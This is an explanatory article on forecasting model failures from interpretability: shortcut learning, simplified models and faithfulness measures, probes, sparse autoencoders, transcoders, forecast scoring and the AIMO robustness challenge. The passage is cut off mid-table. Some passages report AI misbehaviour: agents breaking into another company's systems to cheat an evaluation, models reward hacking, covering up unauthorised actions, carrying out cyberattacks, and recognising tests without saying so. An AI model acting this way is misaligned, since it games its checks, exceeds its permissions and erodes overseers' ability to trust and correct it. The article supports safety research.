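# Using interpretability to predict failures and unsafe behaviour in deployed AI models

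## What is being predicted and why researchers look inside the model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They run the network on many examples and adjust the weights after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Once the trained model is deployed, other people use it on inputs of their own, and developers cannot test all of those inputs beforehand. Predicting how the model will behave on them requires extrapolating, either from its answers to test questions or from an account of how it arrives at its answers, which interpretability aims to supply.

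An experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows how little test answers can reveal. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT further on a standard collection of sentence pairs. The task, called natural language inference, was to judge whether the first sentence in each pair entails the second. The copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the random starting values of a small output layer and the random grouping of the training examples. On unseen pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset that tests whether a model takes account of syntax. On pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second, accuracy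 ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

A copy that gets every such pair wrong has learned a rule rather than guessing. The rule is roughly that two sentences made of the same words mean the same thing, and it works on most of the training pairs. Other copies learned something closer to the intended rule, which depends on who did what to whom, though even the best copy got a third of the swapped pairs wrong. A developer could not tell from the original test scores which kind of copy they had.

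The weights did differ, however. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 copies. Every possible setting of the weights can be thought of as a point on a map, where the height of the ground shows how badly the network does on its training task. Training moves the network downhill. The copies ended up in two valleys, and sorting them by valley gave essentially the same groups as sorting them by their score on one part of HANS, with the copies that did relatively well in one valley and those that failed badly in the other. This is not yet a prediction, because somebody still had to run HANS on a few copies to find out which valley held the ones that used the shortcut. But it does show that the networks contained information about their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs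 that their test scores did not reveal.

When a suitable test such as HANS exists, it is worth running on every model. But the designers of HANS had to suspect the word-matching shortcut before they could write sentences that expose it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often find such faults by chance or intuition. Random testing doesn't reliably find them either, because even a large sample of ordinary inputs can miss a rare failure.

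Models other than BERT learn shortcuts too. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) traces shortcuts to a preference for simple rules, which usually helps a learner. Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training set contains only 01 and 0011. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than a rule that counts, and the training data give no reason to prefer the longer one. The short rule is a reasonable choice as long as new strings come from the same source as the training strings, but it fails on 000111.

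Statisticians call the source of a set of data its distribution. Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution. Inputs that differ from them systematically, for example by being longer, more deeply nested or in another language, are out-of-distribution, and the move from one to the other is a distribution shift. The swapped sentences were one such shift. Deployment usually brings several, often without anyone noticing. Researchers hope that a network's internals on familiar inputs already contain signs of what it will do on unfamiliar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds such signs in small models that could reach perfect accuracy on their training data either by counting brackets or by tracking their nesting.

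### What there is to see inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vectors it received, so every token has a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts these totals into scores for possible outputs, such as the next word. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They are new for every input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Interpretability researchers work mostly with activations because they are easy to record. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente,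 Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that raw activations are opaque to a human reader.

A layer has two parts. One consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. To work out who visited whom, a model has to bring something about "doctor" to the position of "visited", and an attention head can do that. If the matrix *X* holds one row of activations per token, the head computes

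$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(XW_Q\,(XW_K)^{\top}\big)\,XW_V W_O$$

where the four *W* matrices are weights from training. The first two give each token a query and a key. Multiplying one token's query by another's key yields a score for how well they match, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Those shares are the attention pattern. The last two matrices determine what content travels along it. The first half of the formula therefore settles where information comes from, and the second half what arrives.

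The other part of a layer consists of neurons and works on each token separately. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the running total. Some neurons respond to a recognisable kind of input, but a property of the text may also be spread over many neurons. A feature is any property that the network represents in its activations. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of activations that grows as the property becomes more pronounced. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, typically a few heads and neurons, that together carry out some behaviour.

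Researchers use several standard tools to find features and circuits. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An ablation removes or neutralises a component so that researchers can see how the output changes. A network can represent information without using it, so a probe might well recover the subject of a sentence from a copy of BERT that ignores syntax when it answers. Ablation, by contrast, tests whether the output depends on the component, but only for the inputs researchers test.

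### From a simplified model to a prediction

Even a small network performs too many operations for a person to follow one by one. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers replace the network, or part of it, with something simpler and study the replacement until they understand how it solves the task. Ideally, this understanding lets them predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, "and thereby anticipate failure cases or potentially unsafe behavior".

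The replacement is a simplified model. It may keep only the few directions along which the activations vary most, or it may sort activations into clusters and treat all members of a cluster alike. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches the original. In the weaker sense, only the outputs have to match, while a stricter sense also requires the simplified model to produce them for the same internal reasons. For example, on familiar sentence pairs, a copy of BERT that matched words gave outputs close to those of a copy that used syntax, but for different reasons.

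Researchers check that a simplified model agrees with the original model on some set of inputs. They then study how the simplified model works, use that to predict what it will do on a new input, and conclude that the original will do the same. This conclusion holds only if the two models also agree on the new input, which the check did not cover.

Friedman and colleagues give two reasons why a simplification that matches the model on some inputs might not match it on others. First, many simplifications depend on data. Researchers use a particular set of inputs to calculate which directions are important, and other inputs may vary along the directions they discarded. Second, even a simplification that uses no data may look accurate on familiar inputs and go wrong elsewhere.

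Suppose the network trained on strings of 0s and 1s has learned to count properly, and the researcher's simplified model of it is the list containing 01 and 0011. The list matches the network exactly on the training set, and the researcher understands it completely, but it wrongly predicts that the network will reject 000111. The ambiguity in the training data that lets a network settle on a shortcut also lets a researcher settle on one, and understanding the simplified model more thoroughly doesn't prevent this. Friedman and colleagues studied small models of bracket strings and computer code, and found that some simplified versions did worse than the original on new inputs and others did better. The ones that do better are more dangerous for someone looking for failures, because they hide real faults, while the ones that do worse raise false alarms.

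Researchers can misinterpret a component even when they measure its activity accurately. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the article must be masculine or feminine. In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron is active whenever the system writes the masculine article, but recording its activity on such data cannot show whether it responds to doctors or to men. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two, because the neuron would push towards the masculine article only if it responds to doctors. In that case, the system has a bias that its users will encounter.

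Some researchers want to do without the second network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, contrasts studying a network's own neurons and circuits with training a decomposition, such as a sparse autoencoder, and studying that instead. Cammarata holds that most neurons are understandable as they stand, even in very large models. If so, studying them directly removes one source of mismatch. The doctor problem remains, because "this neuron responds to doctors" is itself a simplification that somebody worked out from particular inputs.

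### Explaining, detecting and editing

Machine-learning researchers use "prediction" for whatever a model outputs, such as a label or the next word. Lee and colleagues contrast this with prediction in the scientific sense, in which a theory implies what should happen under stated conditions and the result counts for or against the theory. The word "forecast" avoids confusion between the two. A forecast is a statement, made before the test, of how a model will behave on specified inputs.

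Much of the work that looks inside models has a purpose other than prediction, such as explaining a model's behaviour after the event. When a model has done something unwanted, investigators can rerun the exact text that led up to the act and look for what caused it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has put a good deal of effort into such investigations. Unlike forecasters, these investigators know both the input and the outcome. However, a mistaken explanation can fit one known outcome as well as the true explanation does.

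Detection takes place while the model is running. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which is when a model earns a good score by cheating at the task. It opens with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Because such a probe reads the model's activations in the case being checked, nobody has to know in advance which tasks will lead a model to cheat, whereas forecasting requires identifying those tasks before the activations exist.

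The distinction between detection and prediction is somewhat less clear in audits before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences, and Anthropic used it when auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6. The translations suggested that the model had sometimes represented internally that it was being tested without writing so. Detecting this matters for prediction because behaviour in a test that the model has identified as a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave with ordinary users.

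Editing changes the model, for example by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to push the output in some direction. A component can be good for steering but mediocre for other tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons steered models about as well as purpose-built methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined attempts to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tried appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An edit can therefore have the intended effect on a test and still be a poor basis for predicting that the knowledge will never resurface.

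This work has become more pressing in late 2026, for reasons Lindsey gave on 3 December when explaining why Anthropic's team now favours research with a use in the next 6 to 18 months. Until recently, developers could learn a lot by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering, but this source is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey wants interpretability to help understand such behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how future training will affect a model's alignment, meaning how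 closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anticipating the effects of future training is especially demanding because the models do not yet exist, so nobody can record their activations.

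## Stating a forecast that can be checked

A checkable forecast specifies the model, the inputs and the behaviour that would count as a hit or a miss. "This model may struggle with unusual inputs" is hardly a forecast, because nothing the model did could prove it wrong. The forecaster has to choose a target before specifying the model, inputs and behaviour.

### What to forecast

The narrowest forecasts concern a single answer or action. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that a model's output is correct. One of its methods checks whether the model computes the intermediate quantities that a systematic solution needs. One task in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, is to predict from the conversation so far whether Google's model Gemma 3 27B will shut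 itself down in its next reply. The opening message contains a question and a note offering Gemma a command to delete itself if it gets frustrated. The user then keeps telling Gemma that its answer is wrong.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single run is weak evidence of what a model tends to do in a given conversation. Ivanova and colleagues therefore generated Gemma's next reply 30 times. In another of their tasks, the forecaster predicts whether the model Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning and give its answer. They labelled a case "yes" only if the model stopped soon afterwards in at least 45 of 50 reruns, and "no" only if it carried on for much longer in at least 45, and they discarded the rest. This gives every remaining case a clear outcome, but it makes the test easier than deployment, where the forecaster must handle mixed cases too.

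A forecast can cover many inputs at once by naming the rule that a model will follow. In the bracket experiments of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, the strings that models learned to reject broke both the counting rule and the nesting rule, so the training data didn't distinguish between the two. The string ")(" satisfies the counting rule, because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but breaks the nesting rule, because they are in the wrong order. A forecast that a model follows the nesting rule therefore implies that the model will reject ")(" and all other strings that satisfy only the counting rule.

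Often nobody has a list of candidate rules, and the useful forecast is which kinds of input the model will fail on. Lee and colleagues imagine that no researcher has ever thought of gender bias in translation. In their example, someone studying a translation system finds that its internal representations of profession and gender are entangled, and writes test sentences that depart from the usual pairings, such as one about a female doctor. The researcher can forecast that the system will mistranslate these sentences even if the existing data contains no female doctors.

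A forecast can also state how often a rare output will occur. A developer might forecast that a model will give usable instructions for making a weapon in fewer than one in a million requests. A test of a few thousand requests would probably produce no such output whether the forecast was right or badly wrong, so estimating such low rates requires specialised methods.

The last thing to forecast is which traits a round of training will produce. Suppose a company plans to train a model further on customer-service chats, and a researcher forecasts that the new model will agree with users' mistakes more often. To make this forecast checkable, the researcher has to specify the training data, the training method and the test for agreeing with mistakes before training starts.

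### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

A forecast based on a model's internals is only as reliable as the underlying claim about those internals. Lee and colleagues ask that such a claim be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. They cite Leavitt and Morcos's argument that attention heat maps and pictures of what a component responds to often help researchers build intuitions without ruling anything out. A claim is reproducible if the same method keeps finding the same mechanism, both when researchers repeat the analysis and when they change the inputs slightly. It is predictive if it implies what should happen under conditions nobody has yet observed.

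Their translation example shows why the first two demands are not enough. In it, one neuron might respond to doctors or to men, because the two coincide in the training data. The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio" is a valid translation and the output alone is no evidence of bias. The two interpretations of the neuron imply the following.

| Person in the sentence | If the neuron responds to doctors | If the neuron responds to men |
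|---|---|---|
| A man who is a doctor | active | active |
| A woman who is not a doctor | inactive | inactive |
| A woman who is a doctor | active | inactive |
| A man who is not a doctor | inactive | active |

The training data contain only people from the first two rows. The claim "this neuron responds to doctors" is falsifiable, because finding the neuron inactive on a sentence about a female doctor would refute it. It is also reproducible, since any number of fresh samples from the same source will confirm it. But those samples confirm "this neuron responds to men" just as well. Testing the neuron on people from the last two rows would distinguish the two claims. It could also give a result that fits neither, such as activity for anyone who is either a doctor or a man.

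The outcome determines what researchers should do next. If the neuron responds to doctors, they can use it to catch individual biased translations without collecting statistics over a whole test set. If it responds to men, it is doing what Spanish grammar requires, and switching it off would damage correct translations.

Lee and colleagues are not entirely consistent about reproducibility. At one point they require a reproducible interpretation to hold out of distribution, which would rule out at least one of the two readings, but later they count both readings as reproducible. The later, weaker sense is more useful because it separates confirming a claim on familiar data from testing it on new data.

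They also grade four families of methods, and none meets all three demands. Attention maps fail all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because the features they find depend on their training data. Probes pass on reproducibility but get only a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which are networks built to reach decisions through concepts that experts chose, are falsifiable but not predictive. These grades are a position paper's judgement, and a particular probe may well do better or worse than probes in general.

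### Scoring forecasts

Most forecasters give each case a number, such as an estimated chance of failure. The usual summary of how good these numbers are is the AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one case at random from those that failed and one from those that did not, and call their scores $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

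If two failures have scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two successes have 0.6 and 0.1, the failure has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores, but someone using the forecast usually has to pick a threshold above which to act. In the task about when Qwen3-32B stops reasoning, Ivanova and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, read the reasoning so far and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to end soon. On familiar material these ratings had an AUC-ROC of 0.60 to 0.62, a little better than guessing. With a threshold applied, they gave a "yes" in 67% to 76% of cases, and in 93% when the threshold was tuned on unfamiliar material, although the correct answer was "yes" in only half. The researchers therefore also report the share of actual positives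 correctly identified multiplied by the same share for actual negatives. On this measure, tossing a coin scores 0.25 and always answering "yes" scores 0.

The forecaster should choose the threshold, and the shift to test it on, before seeing test results. Otherwise they can easily pick a shift that suits the method. Ivanova and colleagues tuned their thresholds on separate validation data and then froze them. For the unfamiliar condition of the stopping task, they trained the probes on chemistry questions, everyday dilemmas and other non-mathematical material, then tested them on mathematical puzzles. The probes still reached an AUC-ROC above 0.90, so the activations contained a signal that carried over from one kind of problem to the other.

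A high score doesn't show that the forecaster needed to look inside the model. For example, long stretches of reasoning are more likely to be near their end, so a probe could succeed by tracking length alone. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the two outcomes among test cases of similar length. They also tried a classifier that uses only word frequencies in the written reasoning. Across their seven main tasks, it was among the best methods on unfamiliar data, ahead of GPT-5.2 and level with some of the probes. A method that relies on internals should at least beat this simple baseline.

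The model's own confidence in its answer is another baseline that is easy to obtain. A third, often the hardest to beat, is a behavioural test that runs the model on a few altered versions of the question. Forecasting from internals is worth the extra effort mainly when such tests would take too many resources, or when nobody knows which alterations to try.

### When failures are rare

Researchers often test forecasters on sets with equal numbers of failures and successes, but deployed models seldom fail on half their requests. Suppose a model handles a million requests and fails on 100 of them, and a forecaster catches 90% of the failures while wrongly flagging 1% of the other requests. It flags 90 failures and 9,999 successes, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags are correct.

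On a balanced test set of 100 failures and 100 successes, the same forecaster would raise 91 flags, of which 90 would be real. If it only flags or does not flag, its AUC-ROC would be 0.945 on both sets, because AUC-ROC compares one failure with one success however many of each there are. Accuracy is even less useful, because a forecaster that never flags anything is right on about 99.99% of the million requests, compared with about 99.0% for the one that catches 90 failures.

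Whether 10,089 flags are too many depends on how they are used. A developer who can rerun or read the flagged requests only has to search about 1% of the original set to find most of the failures. But a system that blocks every flagged request would turn away 111 harmless ones for each failure it stops. For half the flags to mark real failures, the rate of false flags would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 11,000, and a test set with 100 successes is too small to measure a rate that low. Developers therefore also need to test forecasters on many ordinary requests.

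### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a forecasting competition to test whether interpretability can distinguish stable mathematical reasoning from brittle shortcuts. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for AI systems. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, accepted the challenge as one of its 16 competitions for the year. Each case consists of a problem, a model that solves it, and a set of ways to alter the problem. The entrant's program predicts whether the model's success will survive those changes ("robust") or not ("spurious").

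Mathematicians turned olympiad problems into templates, each with a short program that computes the correct answer when the organisers change the numbers. Other changes include rewording, new names, typing errors, irrelevant information and a different subject setting. Experts also make subtler edits, some of which make the problem unsolvable, so the correct response is to say so. In examples the organisers published, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and a Qwen3.5 model's fell from 100% to 10% on a problem that had been made unsolvable.

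The exact labelling rule appears in a report by one team of entrants, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*. Write $a_0$ for the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the original problem, and $a_\phi$ for its accuracy after alterations of type $\phi$. Only problems with $a_0 = 1$ receive a label, which depends on the largest drop:

$$\Delta = \max_{\phi}\,(a_0 - a_\phi)$$

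The label is "robust" if the drop is at most 0.10 and "spurious" if it is at least 0.25. Cases in between receive no label.

Štefánik and colleagues report two baselines for a model with 8 billion parameters, where guessing would give 50%. A probe on the activations at the last token of the problem was right up to 58% of the time (±7.5 points). A classifier based on signs of the model's confidence while it reasons reached 69% (±10 points). The 58% is probably too high, because it comes from the best-performing layer, and among dozens of layers some will score well by chance. Ishraq and colleagues found that the probes averaged 50.1% across layers, and that choosing the layer without looking at the test cases gave 55.2%.

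Entries to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* were due on 25 October 2026, with a workshop scheduled for 11 December. The organisers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December, but no final results appear to be public as of 5 December. The available results are those of individual teams on small hidden validation sets.

Ishraq and colleagues predicted that a model that had solved a problem would also solve an altered version if the original was easy for it, but not if it was hard. They measured difficulty by how much text a Qwen model generates when solving a problem, and trained probes to estimate this from other models' activations, using 497 olympiad problems without any robustness labels. Their forecaster got 10 of 14 cases right in the track for small models and 14 of 21 in the main track. Making the same prediction for a given model on every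 problem got 9 and 12 right. A lead of one or two cases is weak evidence. The team also used a fixed prediction for 11 of the 21 main-track cases, because they found that the model, gpt-oss-120b, was too large to load.

On 34 published cases the forecaster looks much better, with 28 right and an AUC-ROC of 0.88. But the team had used those same cases to decide that the forecaster should treat easiness as a sign of robustness. A classifier trained to estimate difficulty from the problem's text alone reached an AUC-ROC of 0.87 on them. Looking inside the model might add little here because whenever two models had labels for the same published problem, the labels agreed. So far, the labels mostly show differences between problems, although the challenge is to predict which models are robust.

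The prediction failed on a second collection, the MATH problems, where the AUC-ROC was 0.35 and easier problems were less robust. The team traces most of the reversal to the alterations. On MATH, moving a problem to a different subject setting determined most labels, and the easy problems had undergone this alteration more often. On olympiad problems, the unsolvable versions seem to matter most, though that estimate rests on seven problems. A "spurious" label can therefore mean either that a new setting misled the model or that the model missed a contradiction. Taking the largest drop over all the alterations combines these two failures, which may need different forecasts.

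Another of the team's methods shows why the direction of a forecast has to be fixed in advance. It scored problems by how familiar their wording was to the model. It had an AUC-ROC of 0.867 on the team's own data but got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right, which is worse than chance. Reversing every verdict would make 10 right, so a forecaster who can choose the direction after seeing the score can always get at least half right. Repeated submissions also leaked information. The team entered the same verdict for all of one model's hidden cases, used the change in score to work out how many were robust, and set its thresholds accordingly. The private final test has new problems, and those thresholds will be wrong if its mix of robust and spurious cases is different.

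## Simplifying a model and measuring how faithful the result is

Every way of simplifying a model throws information away, and on an unfamiliar input the missing information may be what decides the answer.

### Simplifying an attention head

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to complete strings of brackets and then simplified the models' attention heads in three ways. The strings had 20 types of bracket, so a model had to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket to choose the right closing one. An attention head finds it by comparing the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens.

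One way to simplify the queries and keys is to keep only the directions along which they vary most. The researchers ran 1,000 training strings through a model and stacked the resulting queries and keys as the rows of a matrix $M$. Singular value decomposition factors such a matrix as

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are directions called singular vectors. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, written $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how far the data extend along each direction. Projecting onto the top $k$ directions means replacing every query or key $x$ with $V_kV_k^{\top}x$, where $V_k$ holds the first $k$ columns of $V$. This sets the components of $x$ along the other directions to zero. When Friedman and colleagues plotted brackets along two of these directions, they could see each bracket's nesting depth, which suggested that the head finds a bracket's partner by matching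 depths. The technique is older than transformers. In 1991, Elman applied principal component analysis, a closely related method, to a network that read sentences word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

Clustering sorts the queries and keys into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group, which discards all differences within the group. A researcher can then describe the attention head as a list of cases, such as "queries in group 4 attend to keys in group 7". But the list has no cases for kinds of input that weren't in the sample. If a bracket is nested more deeply than any in the sample, its key still goes to the nearest existing centre, however far away that is.

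The third simplification leaves the queries and keys unchanged but makes each head attend only to its top token. If a head divides its attention among three tokens in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the simplified head gives all of it to the first, and the other two no longer have any influence. Friedman and colleagues had good reason to try this, because earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on brackets put almost all their final-layer attention on one token.

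### Keeping only a circuit

Researchers can also leave some components intact and disable the rest. If the model still shows the behaviour, the intact components form a circuit for it. Disabling a component means replacing its activation $f(x)$. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the usual replacements as zero, the component's average activation over a dataset, or its activation $f(\tilde{x})$ on a different input $\tilde{x}$.

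One experiment swapped activations between inputs in a transformer that classifies sounds. The model correctly identified one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. Rerunning the rain recording with the activation that the first block's neurons had produced for the vacuum cleaner raised the model's score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed its answer. Doing the same in the second or third block also changed the answer. This is direct evidence that those neurons can determine the output, though only for this pair of recordings.

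Swapping components one at a time requires a separate run for each. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the effect on some measure $M$ of the output from its gradient:

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial f(x)}\cdot\big(f(\tilde{x})-f(x)\big)$$

The estimate assumes the network's output changes linearly, so it can miss a component whose effect appears only after a large change.

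A circuit keeps its components' original weights, so it distorts the model less than a cluster centre does. The risk is that researchers leave out a component that matters, for example one that handles longer strings or another language.

### Sparse dictionaries and replacement models

In the standard version that Cirillo and colleagues describe, a sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

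$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}h+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The entries of $h$ show how strongly each feature is present, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ from them. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. There are more features than entries in $x$, and training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activity, so most features are zero on any given input and a person has only a short list to read. The features do not capture the remainder $x-\hat{x}$. Cirillo and colleagues point out that the dictionary may not have a feature for the concept a researcher is looking for. If a hazard was rare in the dictionary's training data, the evidence for it may be in the remainder.

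A transcoder replaces a layer's neurons with a dictionary of sparse features, which it uses to predict the neurons' output from their input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the model's neurons with these features, while keeping its attention heads, produces what they call a replacement model.

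In one study, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on any token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that differs from the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for predicting what the original will do.

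To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real neurons' output on that prompt and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but because it is built to do so, the match is not evidence that the features are right. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges further away. Each new prompt requires new error terms and attention patterns, which the researchers can get only by running the original model.

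Freezing attention also leaves out part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The local model attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but cannot show that the attention heads attended to that word because it also came after "Aunt". Someone with only this account could not predict what the model would do if the text mentioned two aunts.

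The local model is already a simplification, but it is still too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They typically remove nine tenths of the features and other elements, and the pruned version that readers see explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

### Which simplifications depend on data

The methods differ in whether researchers need example inputs to build the simplified model.

| Simplification | Keeps | Discards | Needs example inputs? |
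|---|---|---|---|
| Top singular vectors | Directions with the most variation | Everything along other directions | Yes, to find the directions |
| Cluster centres | The group an activation belongs to | Differences within a group | Yes, to place the centres |
| All-or-nothing attention | The highest-scoring token | The other tokens' shares | No |
| Circuit | Selected components | The other components' effects | Yes, to select components and often to fill in for the rest |
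| Sparse autoencoder | Active dictionary features | The reconstruction error | Yes, to train the dictionary |
| Transcoder | Active features in place of neurons | The reconstruction error and the neurons' own steps | Yes, to train the dictionary |

When a simplified model is fitted to a sample, forecasts based on it can fail because of something that never varied in that sample. Friedman and colleagues give a parallel from neuroscience. Early researchers studied the retina by showing it simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, and no number of experiments with bars and grids could have revealed that.

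All-or-nothing attention, which gives all the attention to the top token, can be applied without a data sample. It is harmless as long as that token would have received nearly all the attention anyway. When the original model's attention is more divided, the simplified model may answer correctly where the original is wrong, as Friedman and colleagues found on deeply nested brackets. They chose the rule after observing attention on particular strings, so data influenced the choice of method even though the calculation uses none.

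### Measures of faithfulness

The most direct measure of faithfulness is how often the simplified model and the original make the same final prediction. This is easy to understand and closest to what a forecaster needs, but it depends heavily on the test inputs. If most of the words in the test are easy to predict, almost any simplification will score high. Agreement also ignores confidence, so a prediction that the original model rated only slightly more probable than the alternatives counts the same as one it rated nearly certain.

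For attention heads, researchers can compare the patterns themselves. Let $p$ be the original head's shares of attention over the earlier tokens, $q$ the simplified head's shares, and $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$ their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no token in common. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to one token and 0.1 to another. Making this all-or-nothing produces a divergence of about 0.05, whereas giving everything to the wrong token would produce 0.76. A low divergence shows that information comes from nearly the same places. It doesn't show whether the small difference matters to later layers.

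Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that survives the simplification. For data centred on zero and projected onto the top $k$ singular vectors, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

For dictionaries, researchers often report the error instead. Ameisen and colleagues give a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both measures give large activations more weight than small ones, regardless of how the rest of the network uses them.

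The last common measure is the change in loss when researchers run the model with the simplification in place. A language model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The change in loss accounts for the model's confidence and for what later layers do, but a small increase can mean a large loss of ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model typically made it as bad at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements are the hardest to achieve.

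Some researchers report "loss recovered", which compares the damage from the simplification with the damage from deleting the activations. If the original loss is 2.0, deletion raises it to 12.0 and the simplification raises it to 2.5, the simplification recovered 95% of the loss. As a reply to Bushnaq pointed out, this baseline gives misleadingly high scores. Deleting a whole layer's activations does so much damage that almost any simplification looks good by comparison.

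### An example with two activations

A made-up example shows how a simplification can do well on these measures and then fail. A model's activations are two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and its output is the sign of $a+2b$. On familiar data, $a$ is 3 or −3 and $b$ is 0.5 or −0.5, with all four combinations equally common. The variance is 9 for $a$ and 0.25 for $b$, so $a$ accounts for $9/9.25$, or 97.3%, of the total. The top singular vector points along $a$, and if a researcher keeps only that direction, the simplified model outputs the sign of $a$. Since $2b$ is always 1 or −1, it is too small to change the sign, and the two models agree on all the familiar data.

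On new data, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 or −0.5, with independent signs.

| $a$ | $b$ | $a+2b$ | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | + | + |
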